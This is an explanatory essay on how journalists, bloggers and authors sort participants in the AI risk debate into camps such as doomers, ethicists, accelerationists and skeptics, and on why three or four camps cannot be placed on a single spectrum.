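# Maps of the AI risk debate: how explainers sort people into three or four camps

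## What are these maps, and what do their labels mean?

A map of the AI risk debate sorts people into a few camps and names each one. Journalists began publishing such maps in the spring of 2023, and authors and bloggers have drawn them since. A typical early example is a Washington Post guide, which ITPro Today carried as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). It divides Silicon Valley's AI world into four "rival factions" and describes each faction's argument, the people and money behind it, and how much influence they have.

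The AI Safety faction is made up of researchers who want AI systems to do what their programmers intend. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The AGI Believers, whom the Post found at OpenAI and DeepMind, are excited about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work a person can. The AI Doomers visit the same online forums as the safety researchers and share many of their beliefs, but have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life. The AI Ethicists warn about biased outputs and a flood of synthetic media, and many of them think talk of apocalypse overstates what AI can do and helps companies sell it.

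In principle, a reader with this guide can hear someone speak about AI and infer what else that person believes and who pays for their work. That is a strong claim, because it assumes that opinions about AI come in a few bundles and that the people who hold them form recognisable groups. The Post hedged it by saying that the groups are fairly fluid and that insiders disagree even on basic definitions.

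### What a map sorts

Maps come in four forms, and each commits its maker to something different. A list, such as the Post's, describes camps one by one. Its maker need not specify how far apart they are or whether a person can belong to two of them. A triangle puts three camps at the corners, so each opposes the other two and a mixed view falls somewhere inside. A quadrant chart places people along two axes according to their answers to two questions, such as how capable AI will become and how dangerous it is. Dividing each axis in half gives four cells, which implies that these two questions matter most and that some people belong in every cell. A quiz scores a reader's answers and reports a camp or a point on a chart, so its maker must also decide how much each answer counts.

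A map may sort positions or people, and it is easy to confuse the two. Despite its title, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) is mostly a list of five worries: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. One person can hold all five. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* also sorts positions, grouping them by questions such as what a mind is and whether markets can absorb technological shocks. A reader may combine the answers in any way.

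Like the Post's guide, Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer that began as a talk for new AI journalists, sorts people. Justen sets four conditions for a tribe. Its members see AI as something larger than a new product or the subject of their day job, share core assumptions about it, feel camaraderie with others who think alike, and have some infrastructure in common, such as annual events, funders or forums. Only the first two conditions concern beliefs, so a person could hold every opinion typical of a tribe and still not belong because they lack the social ties or shared infrastructure. Justen therefore warns that a rough affiliation does not reveal anyone's exact beliefs.

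The difference matters in practice because a position can change with the evidence, while a membership is harder to give up. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *some reasons to not say doomer* describes how a label turns a belief that someone holds on present evidence into a lasting property of the person. People tend to agree with those around them, so the labelled beliefs already come in clusters, and the clusters easily become sides. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) add a reason from political science. The more neatly opinions sort into exclusive groups, the fewer people remain who can surprise their own side by agreeing with the other, and the more easily a conflict escalates.

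### The events of 2022 and 2023

The debate is older than the maps, but few outsiders needed a guide to it before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. At the end of that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a long interest in AI risk, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the text, which sets aside the six months for work on shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought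 the letter far too weak and wrote in TIME that the world should shut AI development down, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

The letter also angered researchers who wanted AI companies restrained. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, and within days four of that paper's authors objected. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with several of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." *Statement from the listed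 authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour practices.

A one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks.

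Within about nine weeks, newspaper readers saw the head of OpenAI leave his name off a letter asking for a pause and then sign a warning of extinction, while experts on the harms of AI dismissed much of the alarm as hype. Readers could not easily tell who these people were or why they disagreed, so the maps met a real need. Politicians seemed unsure too. When reporters asked President Biden that April whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen.

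### The four labels

Four labels recur, though not on every map: doomer, ethicist, accelerationist and skeptic. The Post's guide has no heading for accelerationists or for skeptics.

The word *doomer* is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums where people awaited the end of cheap oil. By 2018 it was also the name of a cartoon character, a despairing man in his twenties, and people soon applied it to climate pessimists. In the AI debate it means someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Doomers fear existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, as Bristow and colleagues note, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities, so the two sides can mean different things by the same phrase. Yudkowsky is the standard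 example of a doomer. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of an MIT Technology Review article of December 2025, adds Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

Few of them chose the word. Many prefer to be called advocates for AI safety, according to the same article, and outsiders use "doomer" far more often than the people it describes do, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go very badly at 25 percent, but he told an interviewer in 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer", as Fortune (2025) reported. The word is applied to people with very different beliefs. Some think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices now, while others think it is highly probable. "Doomer" therefore doesn't single out the pessimists, though its practical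 defence is that no polite term does either, since "AI safety" now covers a wide group with varied policies.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will bring about a catastrophe. It began as shorthand on the forum LessWrong and became a common interview question in 2023. The answers run from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to above 95 percent for Yudkowsky. But people often don't specify what counts as doom, by what date, or whether the figure assumes that someone builds AGI, so two people with the same number may not agree. There is also no agreed threshold for calling someone a doomer. The essay's writer had assumed it meant someone above roughly 80 percent, but got several different definitions when asking around at a party.

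*Ethicist* comes from AI ethics, the name of a research field and of a department at several technology companies. Justen dates the scene to the mid-2010s and says it was spurred in part by 2016 research on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. On the maps, an ethicist is someone who puts present harms first: bias, surveillance, labour conditions and concentrated power. The usual examples are Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, and Mitchell, whose title at the AI firm Hugging Face in 2023 was chief ethical scientist. Few object to the word as a job description, but some of these researchers object to where the maps place them. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender described how two journalists had asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, a word that implies the two were once united. She told both journalists that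 the framing was ahistorical.

*Accelerationist* is the one label that people have enthusiastically adopted for themselves. The word came from philosophy, where it is associated with the British writer Nick Land and the idea of speeding up technological change until it transforms society. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Several readers responded by asking what it was, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. His founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from thermodynamics. It describes life as matter that has arranged itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and from this the movement derives a duty to build larger and more intelligent civilisations. The investors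 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan spread a version with much less physics, in which AI should advance quickly, regulation mostly protects large incumbents, and delay leads to deaths that new discoveries would have prevented.

Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* looks for reasons not to adopt the name and finds none. In The Singju Post's transcript of the interview where he rejected the doomer label, Amodei speaks of people who "call themselves optimists or accelerationists", and they do use those names for themselves. According to Justen, fewer people use the e/acc tag now than at its peak in 2024, because much of its spirit has moved into party politics.

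*Skeptic* is an ordinary English word, used here for someone who thinks that claims about AI's power, and so about its dangers and benefits, are exaggerated. Maps usually cite Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, or Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argued in April 2025 that AI is transformative but "normal", as electricity was. Bender often appears here too. TIME describes her as a linguist who does not think of herself as an AI researcher and who became known for debunking inflated claims about machine learning. She is as good an example of a skeptic as of an ethicist, and the two camps are not sharply separated.

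Skeptics have no movement whose name they could accept or refuse. Justen doesn't count the "normal technology" view as a tribe because nobody holds conferences or pays lobbyists on its behalf. The label "skeptic" also doesn't specify what a person doubts. Marcus, for example, doubts the timetable for AGI much more than its danger. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames predictions of imminent AGI for making AI companies too powerful. According to his biographical note, he is not a doomer, but he wants much harder work on AI safety because even ten or twenty years is not long.

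### The two-camp story

The first maps corrected a simpler picture of the debate, which had only two camps. Piper (2022), *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described them in Vox months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers in AI ethics worked on problems such as privacy and bias, including systems that give women lower credit limits than equally qualified men. Researchers in AI alignment worked on the danger that human oversight will fail as AI systems grow more powerful. The quarrel over the pause letter made this division widely known.

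Bristow and colleagues describe the popular version in detail in order to challenge it. In this caricature, ethics researchers care about social harms, which they trace to prejudice and inequality. They think the excitement over AI is unjustified and hold developers responsible for what they build. Alignment researchers care about extinction, which they treat as a technical problem. They think the excitement is justified and see developers as partly constrained by geopolitics and competition. The caricature has some truth in it. Bristow and colleagues trace the conflict partly to a factual disagreement, since alignment researchers generally expect that uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. But both groups distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI, and they support many of the same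 regulations.

The larger problem with the two-camp story is how much it leaves out. Bristow and colleagues list nine questions that divide people in the field, including whether recent systems are a real leap in capability, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. Even with only yes-or-no answers, there would be 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations, and the story covers only two. It also leaves out people who want AI development to go faster.

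Explainers began dividing people into doomers and accelerationists after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Prospect explained the affair as an apparent clash between doomers on the board and accelerationists who opposed them. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) still describes opinion in Silicon Valley as running between two poles, with accelerationists at one end. This division leaves out people who object to biased sentencing software, just as the division between ethics and alignment leaves out people who object to regulation. The alignment researchers in one division are mostly the doomers in the other, so the two together contain three camps, the same number as in the title of Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023).

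## Why did explainers of 2023 count three camps instead of two?

Explainers began to count three camps because two could not account for who sided with whom. The pause letter had divided people who all wanted AI companies restrained, and the heads of some of those companies then signed a warning about extinction. The two-sided quarrel was real. Despite its title, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the December version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, describes "a nascent, identity-based conflict between two groups." But most maps of that year include a third camp, though their makers disagreed about who belongs in it.

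### The maps, from March to September

Stokes (2023) drew one of the earliest maps in *AI Safety*, a 30 March newsletter post about the letter. Stokes divides the Safetyists, who have some worry about AI, by the harm they picture. The "language police", among them Gary Marcus, worry about offensive outputs, disinformation and phishing. The "Chernobylists" expect someone to connect a poorly understood model to a critical system and kill many people, perhaps in one industrial accident or slowly, through a medical chatbot that mishandles drug interactions. The "x-riskers", led by Yudkowsky, expect AGI to end humanity. The camps outside the Safetyists are the Boomers, who judge AI by which side of the American culture war its makers seem to be on, and the Intelligence Deniers, Stokes's name for Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others who reject the idea that the models are intelligent.

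The sorting rule in *AI Safety* is useful, even though the labels are insults and Stokes sides with e/acc. It combines the harm a person fears with a social question, whether that person has let AI override older political loyalties. Stokes noticed that the language police and the x-riskers, old enemies in the culture war, now agreed on slowing AI down. He expected that truce to last. Although his map had half a dozen groups, he predicted that nearly everyone would end up either in e/acc or among the "Butlerians", named after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

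The Washington Post's guide to four factions, which ITPro Today carried on 12 April, names some of their funders. The investor Peter Thiel gave $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, gave it about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. The guide also lists Open Philanthropy under AI Safety, among the donors who helped start research centres. For the ethicists, the Post names researchers but no donors. On influence, it credits the safety researchers with jobs at the leading labs and with a much-cited 2022 survey, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that humans will fail to control AI and that this will end humanity. Policymakers were listening to the ethicists while companies such as Microsoft and Twitter were laying off their ethics teams.

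AI Safety and AI Doomers share a major funder, forums, and many beliefs, and differ mainly in how sure they are of the outcome. A reader who thinks this difference is too small to separate them will count three camps in the Post's guide instead of four: people alarmed about losing control of AI, people eager to build AGI, and ethicists.

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from that summer, sorts experts almost entirely by how confident they are about existential risk. Doomers think catastrophe is nearly certain, often putting the probability above 95 percent. According to the post, this is usually because they believe intelligence has some core ingredient that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and that an AI either has it or doesn't. They expect an AI that acquires it to quickly outstrip people, since it can copy itself and run at digital speed,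 and they expect safety methods that worked on lesser systems to fail on it. They conclude that the only safe course is to stop development. A later addition to the post says doomers may also reach this conclusion because they think AGI will arrive too soon for anyone to solve the problem. The post names Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, an AI safety entrepreneur, as doomers.

Worriers take catastrophe seriously for reasons ranging from misuse to the destabilising of democracy, without being sure of any one scenario. Their stated probabilities run from below 0.1 percent to above 90 percent, so P(doom) alone isn't enough to distinguish a worrier from a doomer. Their policies aren't enough either, since some want to continue AGI research to learn how to control it and others call this reckless. Dismissers hold that existential risk should play no part in policy. Some are confident that dangerous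 AI is far away, or will come gradually enough for society to adapt. Yann LeCun appears here as someone who thinks control will be easy. Others dislike every proposed remedy, and they include both accelerationists who oppose government intervention and ethicists who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

The three camps lie on a line from no worry to near certainty of doom. One reader of the post turned them into a colour scale for how hard AI is to control, with dismissers in green, worriers in yellow and red, and doomers in black.

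*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay that appeared on LessWrong the same summer, sorts people by what they worry about most. Doomers worry that AI will end the world; the essay's examples are Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Boosters, such as Marc Andreessen, LeCun and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, worry that panic and overregulation will keep AI from saving the world. Realists, whom the essay also calls pragmatists, worry about what powerful people will do with AI. Gebru and Kate Crawford worry about large technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about foreign enemies of the United States, above all China.

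The last of the main maps came out in the New York Times in September. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, advise readers to notice the words people use and ask whose interests those words serve. In their essay, which Schneier on Security reprints, doomsayers speak of safety. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and have wealthy backers such as Jaan Tallinn. Reformers speak of ethics or integrity, and include Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Warriors speak of national security and competition. They include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who warns of China while investing in American defence, and Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, whose preferred regulations would be costly for start-ups to follow. Schneier and Sanders first list four vocabularies, with economics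 separate from security, but get three camps by grouping people who fear China with people who hope to make money.

### Who is in the third camp?

Every one of these maps has a camp for people who fear extinction, but they sort everyone else differently. The third camp is the boosters in the LessWrong essay and the warriors in Schneier and Sanders's New York Times essay. The two camps overlap, since Hoffman appears in both as someone who wants AI to go faster. But the LessWrong essay explains his position by his hopes for the technology, while Schneier and Sanders explain it by commercial interest. A reader who treats "booster" and "warrior" as synonyms will miss this disagreement about motive.

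The camps also overlap only partly. The LessWrong essay counts Kitchen and Lind as realists because they fear Chinese power, but Schneier and Sanders would call them warriors. So the realists include people from two camps that the New York Times essay sets against each other. *Three camps* splits the people who fear extinction into doomers and worriers, and groups boosters and many realists together as dismissers. Bengio is a doomer on LessWrong and a doomsayer in the New York Times, while *Three camps* recommends his writing as a statement of the worriers' view.

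Several schemes happen to have three camps, so a reader has to know which scheme is in use to understand what it means to be in the third camp.

### Two against one

Only the LessWrong essay gives an argument for the number. Its central claim is that on almost every important issue two of the camps side against the remaining one, and that the odd one out changes with the issue. It gives three pairings:

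| Claim | Camps that agree | Camp that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious risks, and playing them down harms society | Doomers and realists | Boosters |
| Existential risk should not be a big worry right now | Realists and boosters | Doomers |
| AI is advancing very fast, and AGI may be only a few years away | Boosters and doomers | Realists |

If three camps each give a single answer to a yes-or-no question and don't all agree, the split will always be two against one. The case for counting three camps therefore rests on the odd one out changing from question to question. If it were always the boosters, doomers and realists would in effect be a single camp with some internal disagreements, and two camps would be enough to describe the debate.

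The LessWrong essay's example is a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) records the resolution, that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the teams. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, the co-author of "Stochastic Parrots"), argued against it. The essayist found both opponents persuasive while listening but could not reconcile their arguments. LeCun said that AI would do enormous good and that its dangers were technical problems engineers would solve. Melanie Mitchell doubted that AI could pose an existential threat in the near term and thought job losses and disinformation were more pressing. On the three-camp reading, Bengio and Tegmark were doomers, LeCun was a booster, and Melanie Mitchell was a realist who agreed with LeCun on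 little beyond their conclusion.

Another LessWrong post, *Munk Debate on AI*, confirms the mismatch. It says Melanie Mitchell's central view is that superhuman AI is far off, which LeCun does not seem to believe. It says a better partner for LeCun would have been someone who agreed with him that AGI could easily be made safe.

The audience at the Munk debate could vote only for or against the resolution. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent supported it at the start and 33 percent opposed it. By the end, only 3 percent had changed their opinions, according to Munk Debates (2023), but LeCun and Melanie Mitchell still won because the side that gains support wins. The result doesn't show whether the people who switched had decided that AGI was far off or would be easy to control, and these beliefs have very different consequences for policy.

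One real debate and two imaginary ones (on overregulation and on AGI within five years) are weak evidence for a claim about almost every issue. Better evidence is that people in each camp tend to lump the other two together when they talk about their opponents. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as Prospect quotes it, condemns "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" together, which makes ethicists and doomers a single enemy of progress. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres do something similar from the ethicists' side with the acronym TESCREAL, which they coined for a family of ideas that runs from transhumanism, the hope of surpassing human limits, to effective altruism and longtermism. Prospect uses it to explain both doomers and accelerationists. A map that begins from existential risk, such as *Three camps*, groups ethicists and accelerationists together as dismissers.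 Each of the three pairings in the table has therefore been made by people who weren't trying to support the LessWrong essay.

Stokes had also seen rival groups join forces, and expected them to merge. The LessWrong essay argues that these alliances follow from settled beliefs and are not temporary, and that they shift only because the question shifts. This explains why outsiders found the debate so hard to follow. A newspaper reader who expects two sides, as in arguments over abortion or gun control, will see the same experts as allies one week and opponents the next.

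### Why one line is not enough

If each camp really is the odd one out on some issue, the three can't be placed on a single spectrum. Suppose they are arranged along a line, in any order, and each issue divides the line at one point, with everyone on one side saying yes and everyone on the other saying no. That division can separate either end camp from the other two, but it can't separate the middle camp from both its neighbours, so the middle camp will always agree with at least one of them.

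If three camps sit on a line and a yes-or-no question divides it at one point, the middle camp always agrees with at least one end. That allows six of the eight ways the camps could answer, and excludes the two in which the middle camp disagrees with both ends. In the table, realists are alone on AGI, doomers are alone on existential risk, and boosters are alone in making light of the risks, so none of them can be in the middle and no order works.

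Adding a second axis removes the difficulty. If the camps sit at the corners of a triangle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, so all eight patterns become possible. One axis can measure belief in AI's capabilities and the other concern about its harms. Doomers score high on both, boosters only on capability, and realists only on concern. The question about AGI then divides the camps by belief in capability, and the question about serious risks divides them by concern. The question about existential risk separates doomers from the other two camps with a diagonal line, since only someone who thinks AI will be both powerful and harmful has reason to fear it. This leaves a fourth corner for people who expect little from AI and fear little from it, and a reader of the LessWrong essay soon posted a two-by-two grid that included it.

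Two of the pairings in this rotation follow fairly easily from how the essay defines its camps. It sorts people by their chief worry, so if doomers are by definition the people who worry most about the end of the world, they will stand alone on whether to worry about that now. Any three groups with rival priorities would show the same pattern. The boosters' isolation over the risks of AI is built into the definitions to a similar degree. The pairing of boosters and doomers on AGI concerns a prediction, and neither camp's definition requires it to expect AGI soon. This pairing is also the most open to doubt, because a reader objected that LeCun, the essay's own booster in Toronto, thinks AGI is still a long way off.

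The case for a second axis depends on whether people who want AI built faster also believe, as a group, that it will soon be very powerful. If boosters do not expect AGI soon, realists are not the only camp with that view, and nothing else in the table rules out placing realists between boosters and doomers on a single line.

### When the middle camp stands alone

The argument also assumed that each issue divides the line at only one point, which is often false in politics. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, study votes in which people at opposite extremes give the same answer for contradictory reasons. Liberal and conservative judges may dissent from the same ruling, and legislators at both extremes may reject a moderate bill, some because it goes too far and others because it does not go far enough. The standard methods for measuring ideology from voting records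 assume that this never happens. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) describes a vote in the US House of Representatives in which the Republicans opposed a resolution together with three Democrats, two of whom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, are usually thought to be on their party's far wing. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) reports that a model that allows for such votes fits the votes of US Supreme Court justices substantially better than traditional models.

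A middle camp can therefore hold a view that neither end shares and still sit between the other two on a single line. Among the groups in *Three camps*, for example, only the worriers in the middle can say that today's research on controlling AI could make the difference between safety and catastrophe. Doomers say it couldn't, because they expect the methods to fail on any system that is truly dangerous. Dismissers who think control will be easy also say it couldn't, because they expect the problem to solve itself.

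The European Union's AI Act is a less certain case. In a reply to readers, the LessWrong essayist guessed that realists would call the Act a good start, boosters would say it stifled innovation, and doomers would say it missed the main danger. The doomers' complaint is about the kind of regulation, so the camps don't fit on a line from less regulation to more, even though realists appear to sit in the middle. Doomers think the Act addresses the problems that are easiest to see, and a stricter version of the same law would not satisfy them.

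Even the LessWrong essay's own table fits on a line if a question can cut the line twice. The axis measures how far AI engineers will succeed. Realists expect them to fall short of AGI, doomers expect them to build it and lose control of it, and boosters expect them to build it and keep control. The claim that AGI is near separates realists from the rest with a single cut, and the claim that AI poses serious risks does the same for boosters. The existential threat question needs two cuts because only the doomers, in the middle, answer yes. Realists think AI is too weak to be such a threat, and boosters think it is too well controlled. This is very close to what happened in Toronto, where Melanie Mitchell and LeCun opposed the same resolution from opposite ends of the line.

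So the LessWrong essay shows that a single spectrum needs an exception, not that one is impossible. With that exception, any issue may divide the line at two points, so the line fits every answer three camps could give and no longer predicts who will side with whom. (Three camps at the corners of a triangle predict no more, and a map with two axes needs further evidence too.) We therefore have to choose between the maps by looking at people's reasons, and a line based on engineering success represents the realists' reasons badly. According to the essay, their chief worry is the use of AI by powerful people. That worry gets worse if engineers succeed completely and a few companies or governments own the result. On the line, the same outcome is the good one that boosters hope for. To represent both judgements, a map needs an axis for who holds power over AI as well as some way to show how well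 AI works.

### A triangle of goals

Around the same time, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new ways of governing technology, described a triangle of goals rather than groups of people. Its "transformative technology trilemma" is between progress (advancing what technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). The trilemma covers any technology likely to change society, including AI. A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out how closely it resembled the essay's three camps.

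On this account, each way of governing technology gives up one goal for another and keeps a basic amount of the third. "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress, as when investors fund AGI start-ups with little public oversight. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety, by trusting only a few companies or states with dangerous technology and watching everyone else. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation, through regulation, local decision-making or a halt to investment. *The Collective Intelligence Project*, a shorter statement, matches each with a type of person: market-minded builders, risk-averse technocrats and democrats who put participation first.

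The case against a single line is stronger here because it no longer depends on how people answer yes-or-no questions. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of the mathematics of voting, explains that a group's preferences fit on a line if the options can be arranged so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. With three options, nobody whose preferences fit can rank the middle one last, so no arrangement works if every option is somebody's last choice. This is true of the trilemma, where builders rank safety last, technocrats rank participation last and democrats rank progress last.

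The three groups' full rankings can produce a voting cycle. Builders rank progress first, then participation, then safety. Technocrats rank safety first, then progress, then participation. Democrats rank participation first, then safety, then progress. If the groups were equal in size and voted on the goals two at a time, progress would beat participation, participation would beat safety, and safety would beat progress. Whichever goal was chosen, a majority would prefer another. Voting theorists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century, and they can't arise when an odd number of voters have preferences that fit on a line.

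The corners of the Collective Intelligence Project's triangle only roughly match the LessWrong camps. Boosters resemble the builders, and realists who distrust large companies resemble the democrats. Doomers fit the technocrat corner less well, because the project describes technocracy as keeping technology moving under tight control, and many doomers want AI research to stop. The project puts calls for a halt under shared stagnation, alongside worries about inequality and bias. Yudkowsky's proposal of a worldwide shutdown, enforced by airstrikes, would give up both progress and participation for the sake of safety. A person halfway between the three camps may simply be undecided, whereas the middle of the triangle represents what the project wants, which is institutions that secure all three goals at once.

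## How do four-camp lists and quadrant charts sort people?

Three camps that do not fit on one line can fit on a chart with two axes, but the second axis also creates a fourth cell, and the mapmaker has to decide who belongs there. The mapmaker chooses two questions, splits the range of answers to each in half, names the four resulting cells, and places well-known people in them as examples. The questions and dividing points matter more than the names and examples readers tend to argue about, because they determine who is grouped together.

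### Speed and danger

The plainest example is the grid that Stefan Schubert posted under Adam David Long's LessWrong essay about three camps. Schubert offered it when Long, in *All of Adam David Long's Comments + Replies*, asked for a better name than "realist". The horizontal axis is the speed of progress towards AGI, with slow progress on the left. The vertical axis is riskiness, with greater risk at the bottom.

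Boosters go in the top right, since they expect fast progress and little danger. Doomers go directly below them because they also expect fast progress but see more danger. Realists, who expect slower progress but still see danger, go in the bottom left, and Schubert suggested a name for that cell that refers to "non-existential risks". People who expect slow progress and little danger go in the top left. Schubert thought they might be called skeptics, a narrower use of the word than usual. Emily Bender and Gary Marcus are realists on this grid because they doubt AI's power but see serious harm in it.

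Camps in adjacent cells of such a grid agree on one of its two questions, so doomers agree with boosters on fast progress and with realists on serious risk. Boosters and realists sit at opposite corners and agree on neither question. Yet both say that extinction should not be a big worry now, for the opposite reasons heard in the Toronto debate. Because Schubert's grid sorts people by their reasons, it predicts how they will argue better than how they will vote.

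The "Three Battlelines" chart instead uses time horizon and risk appetite as its axes, neither of which is a forecast about AI. Two people could agree on how quickly AI will improve and how likely it is to end badly, but land in different cells because one is more willing to take risks. Schubert's grid can't show that difference. But "time horizon" needs a careful definition, because a doomer who expects AGI within five years thinks the danger is close and may still care mainly about the generations who would never be born.

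### Three dimensions drawn as two

In *VET* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts views of AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is how good or bad someone thinks AI is. Effectiveness is how well they think it works, including how often it makes mistakes and how close it comes to human ability. Trajectory is how fast they think the technology improves, people adopt it and it changes society. Views on effectiveness and trajectory usually go together, so Morris combines them on the horizontal axis of a chart and puts valence on the vertical axis.

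The cells are four narratives that Morris finds in the American media:

- Hype combines a positive view of AI with strong effectiveness and rapid progress. Morris's examples include essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and Marc Andreessen's manifesto.
- Doom has the same power and speed with a negative valence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton are the main examples.
- Denial combines a negative valence with weak effectiveness and slow progress. It includes Marcus, and also Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together.
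- Normalcy is neutral to positive about AI, and expects moderate effectiveness and slow change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are here for their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, along with the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

Morris sorts narratives, so one person can contribute to several. Altman and Amodei appear under Hype for their essays and under Doom for signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton, a leading voice of Doom, also appears under Hype for suggesting that AI may be conscious. These overlaps fairly record what each person has written or signed, though they would be contradictions on a map that sorted people.

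Morris's valence axis includes expected effects on jobs and the environment, attitudes to capitalism and Donald Trump, and the good or bad motives that some people attribute to AI itself. A person can therefore be low on this axis because they dislike technology companies or because they fear that a machine will want to kill everyone.

The combined horizontal axis raises a harder problem because it works only when people's views on effectiveness match their views on speed. Morris names Normalcy as an exception, since it is moderate on effectiveness but slow on speed. Denial looks like an exception too. Many of its proponents say that AI does not work and that institutions will adopt it too quickly. Morris says these arguments appear to conflict, but both can be true. An employer can rush to buy a bad product, and this combination causes the harm that Bender and Hanna describe. The axis runs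 from "weak and slow" to "strong and fast", so it has no place for the view that AI is weak but will soon be everywhere.

### Four camps on a line

Some explainers list four camps without placing them on a quadrant chart. In *Superagency*, published in January 2025, Reid Hoffman and the technology writer Greg Beato name four: doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers. In their account, doomers believe that in the worst case a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might destroy humanity. Gloomers think this fear distracts from nearer risks such as job losses, disinformation and bias. Zoomers expect the gains from AI to far outweigh the risks. Bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, also expect progress but want people to develop AI with care.

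The four-camp list first separates people who are hopeful about AI from those who are fearful, then divides each group with a different question. The fearful camps, doomers and gloomers, differ over which harm to fear, while the hopeful camps, zoomers and bloomers, differ over how much caution to take. The list doesn't fit a two-by-two grid because a grid needs a second question that divides both groups.

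Hoffman has also described the camps as a line. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he calls doomers and zoomers "the two bracketing concerns" and puts bloomers between them. In the same answer he counts people who worry about military misuse or lost jobs as doomers, so gloomers are no longer a separate camp. Other sources also define gloomers differently. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting a talk Hoffman gave the day before *Superagency* came out, describes them as people who see job loss as inevitable. Kirkus Reviews' review of the book identifies them by their support for official oversight, and the Quartz interviewer pictures them stocking bunkers just in case. Someone who worries about biased hiring software but does not expect mass unemployment is a gloomer by the book's definition but not by Knowledge at Wharton's.

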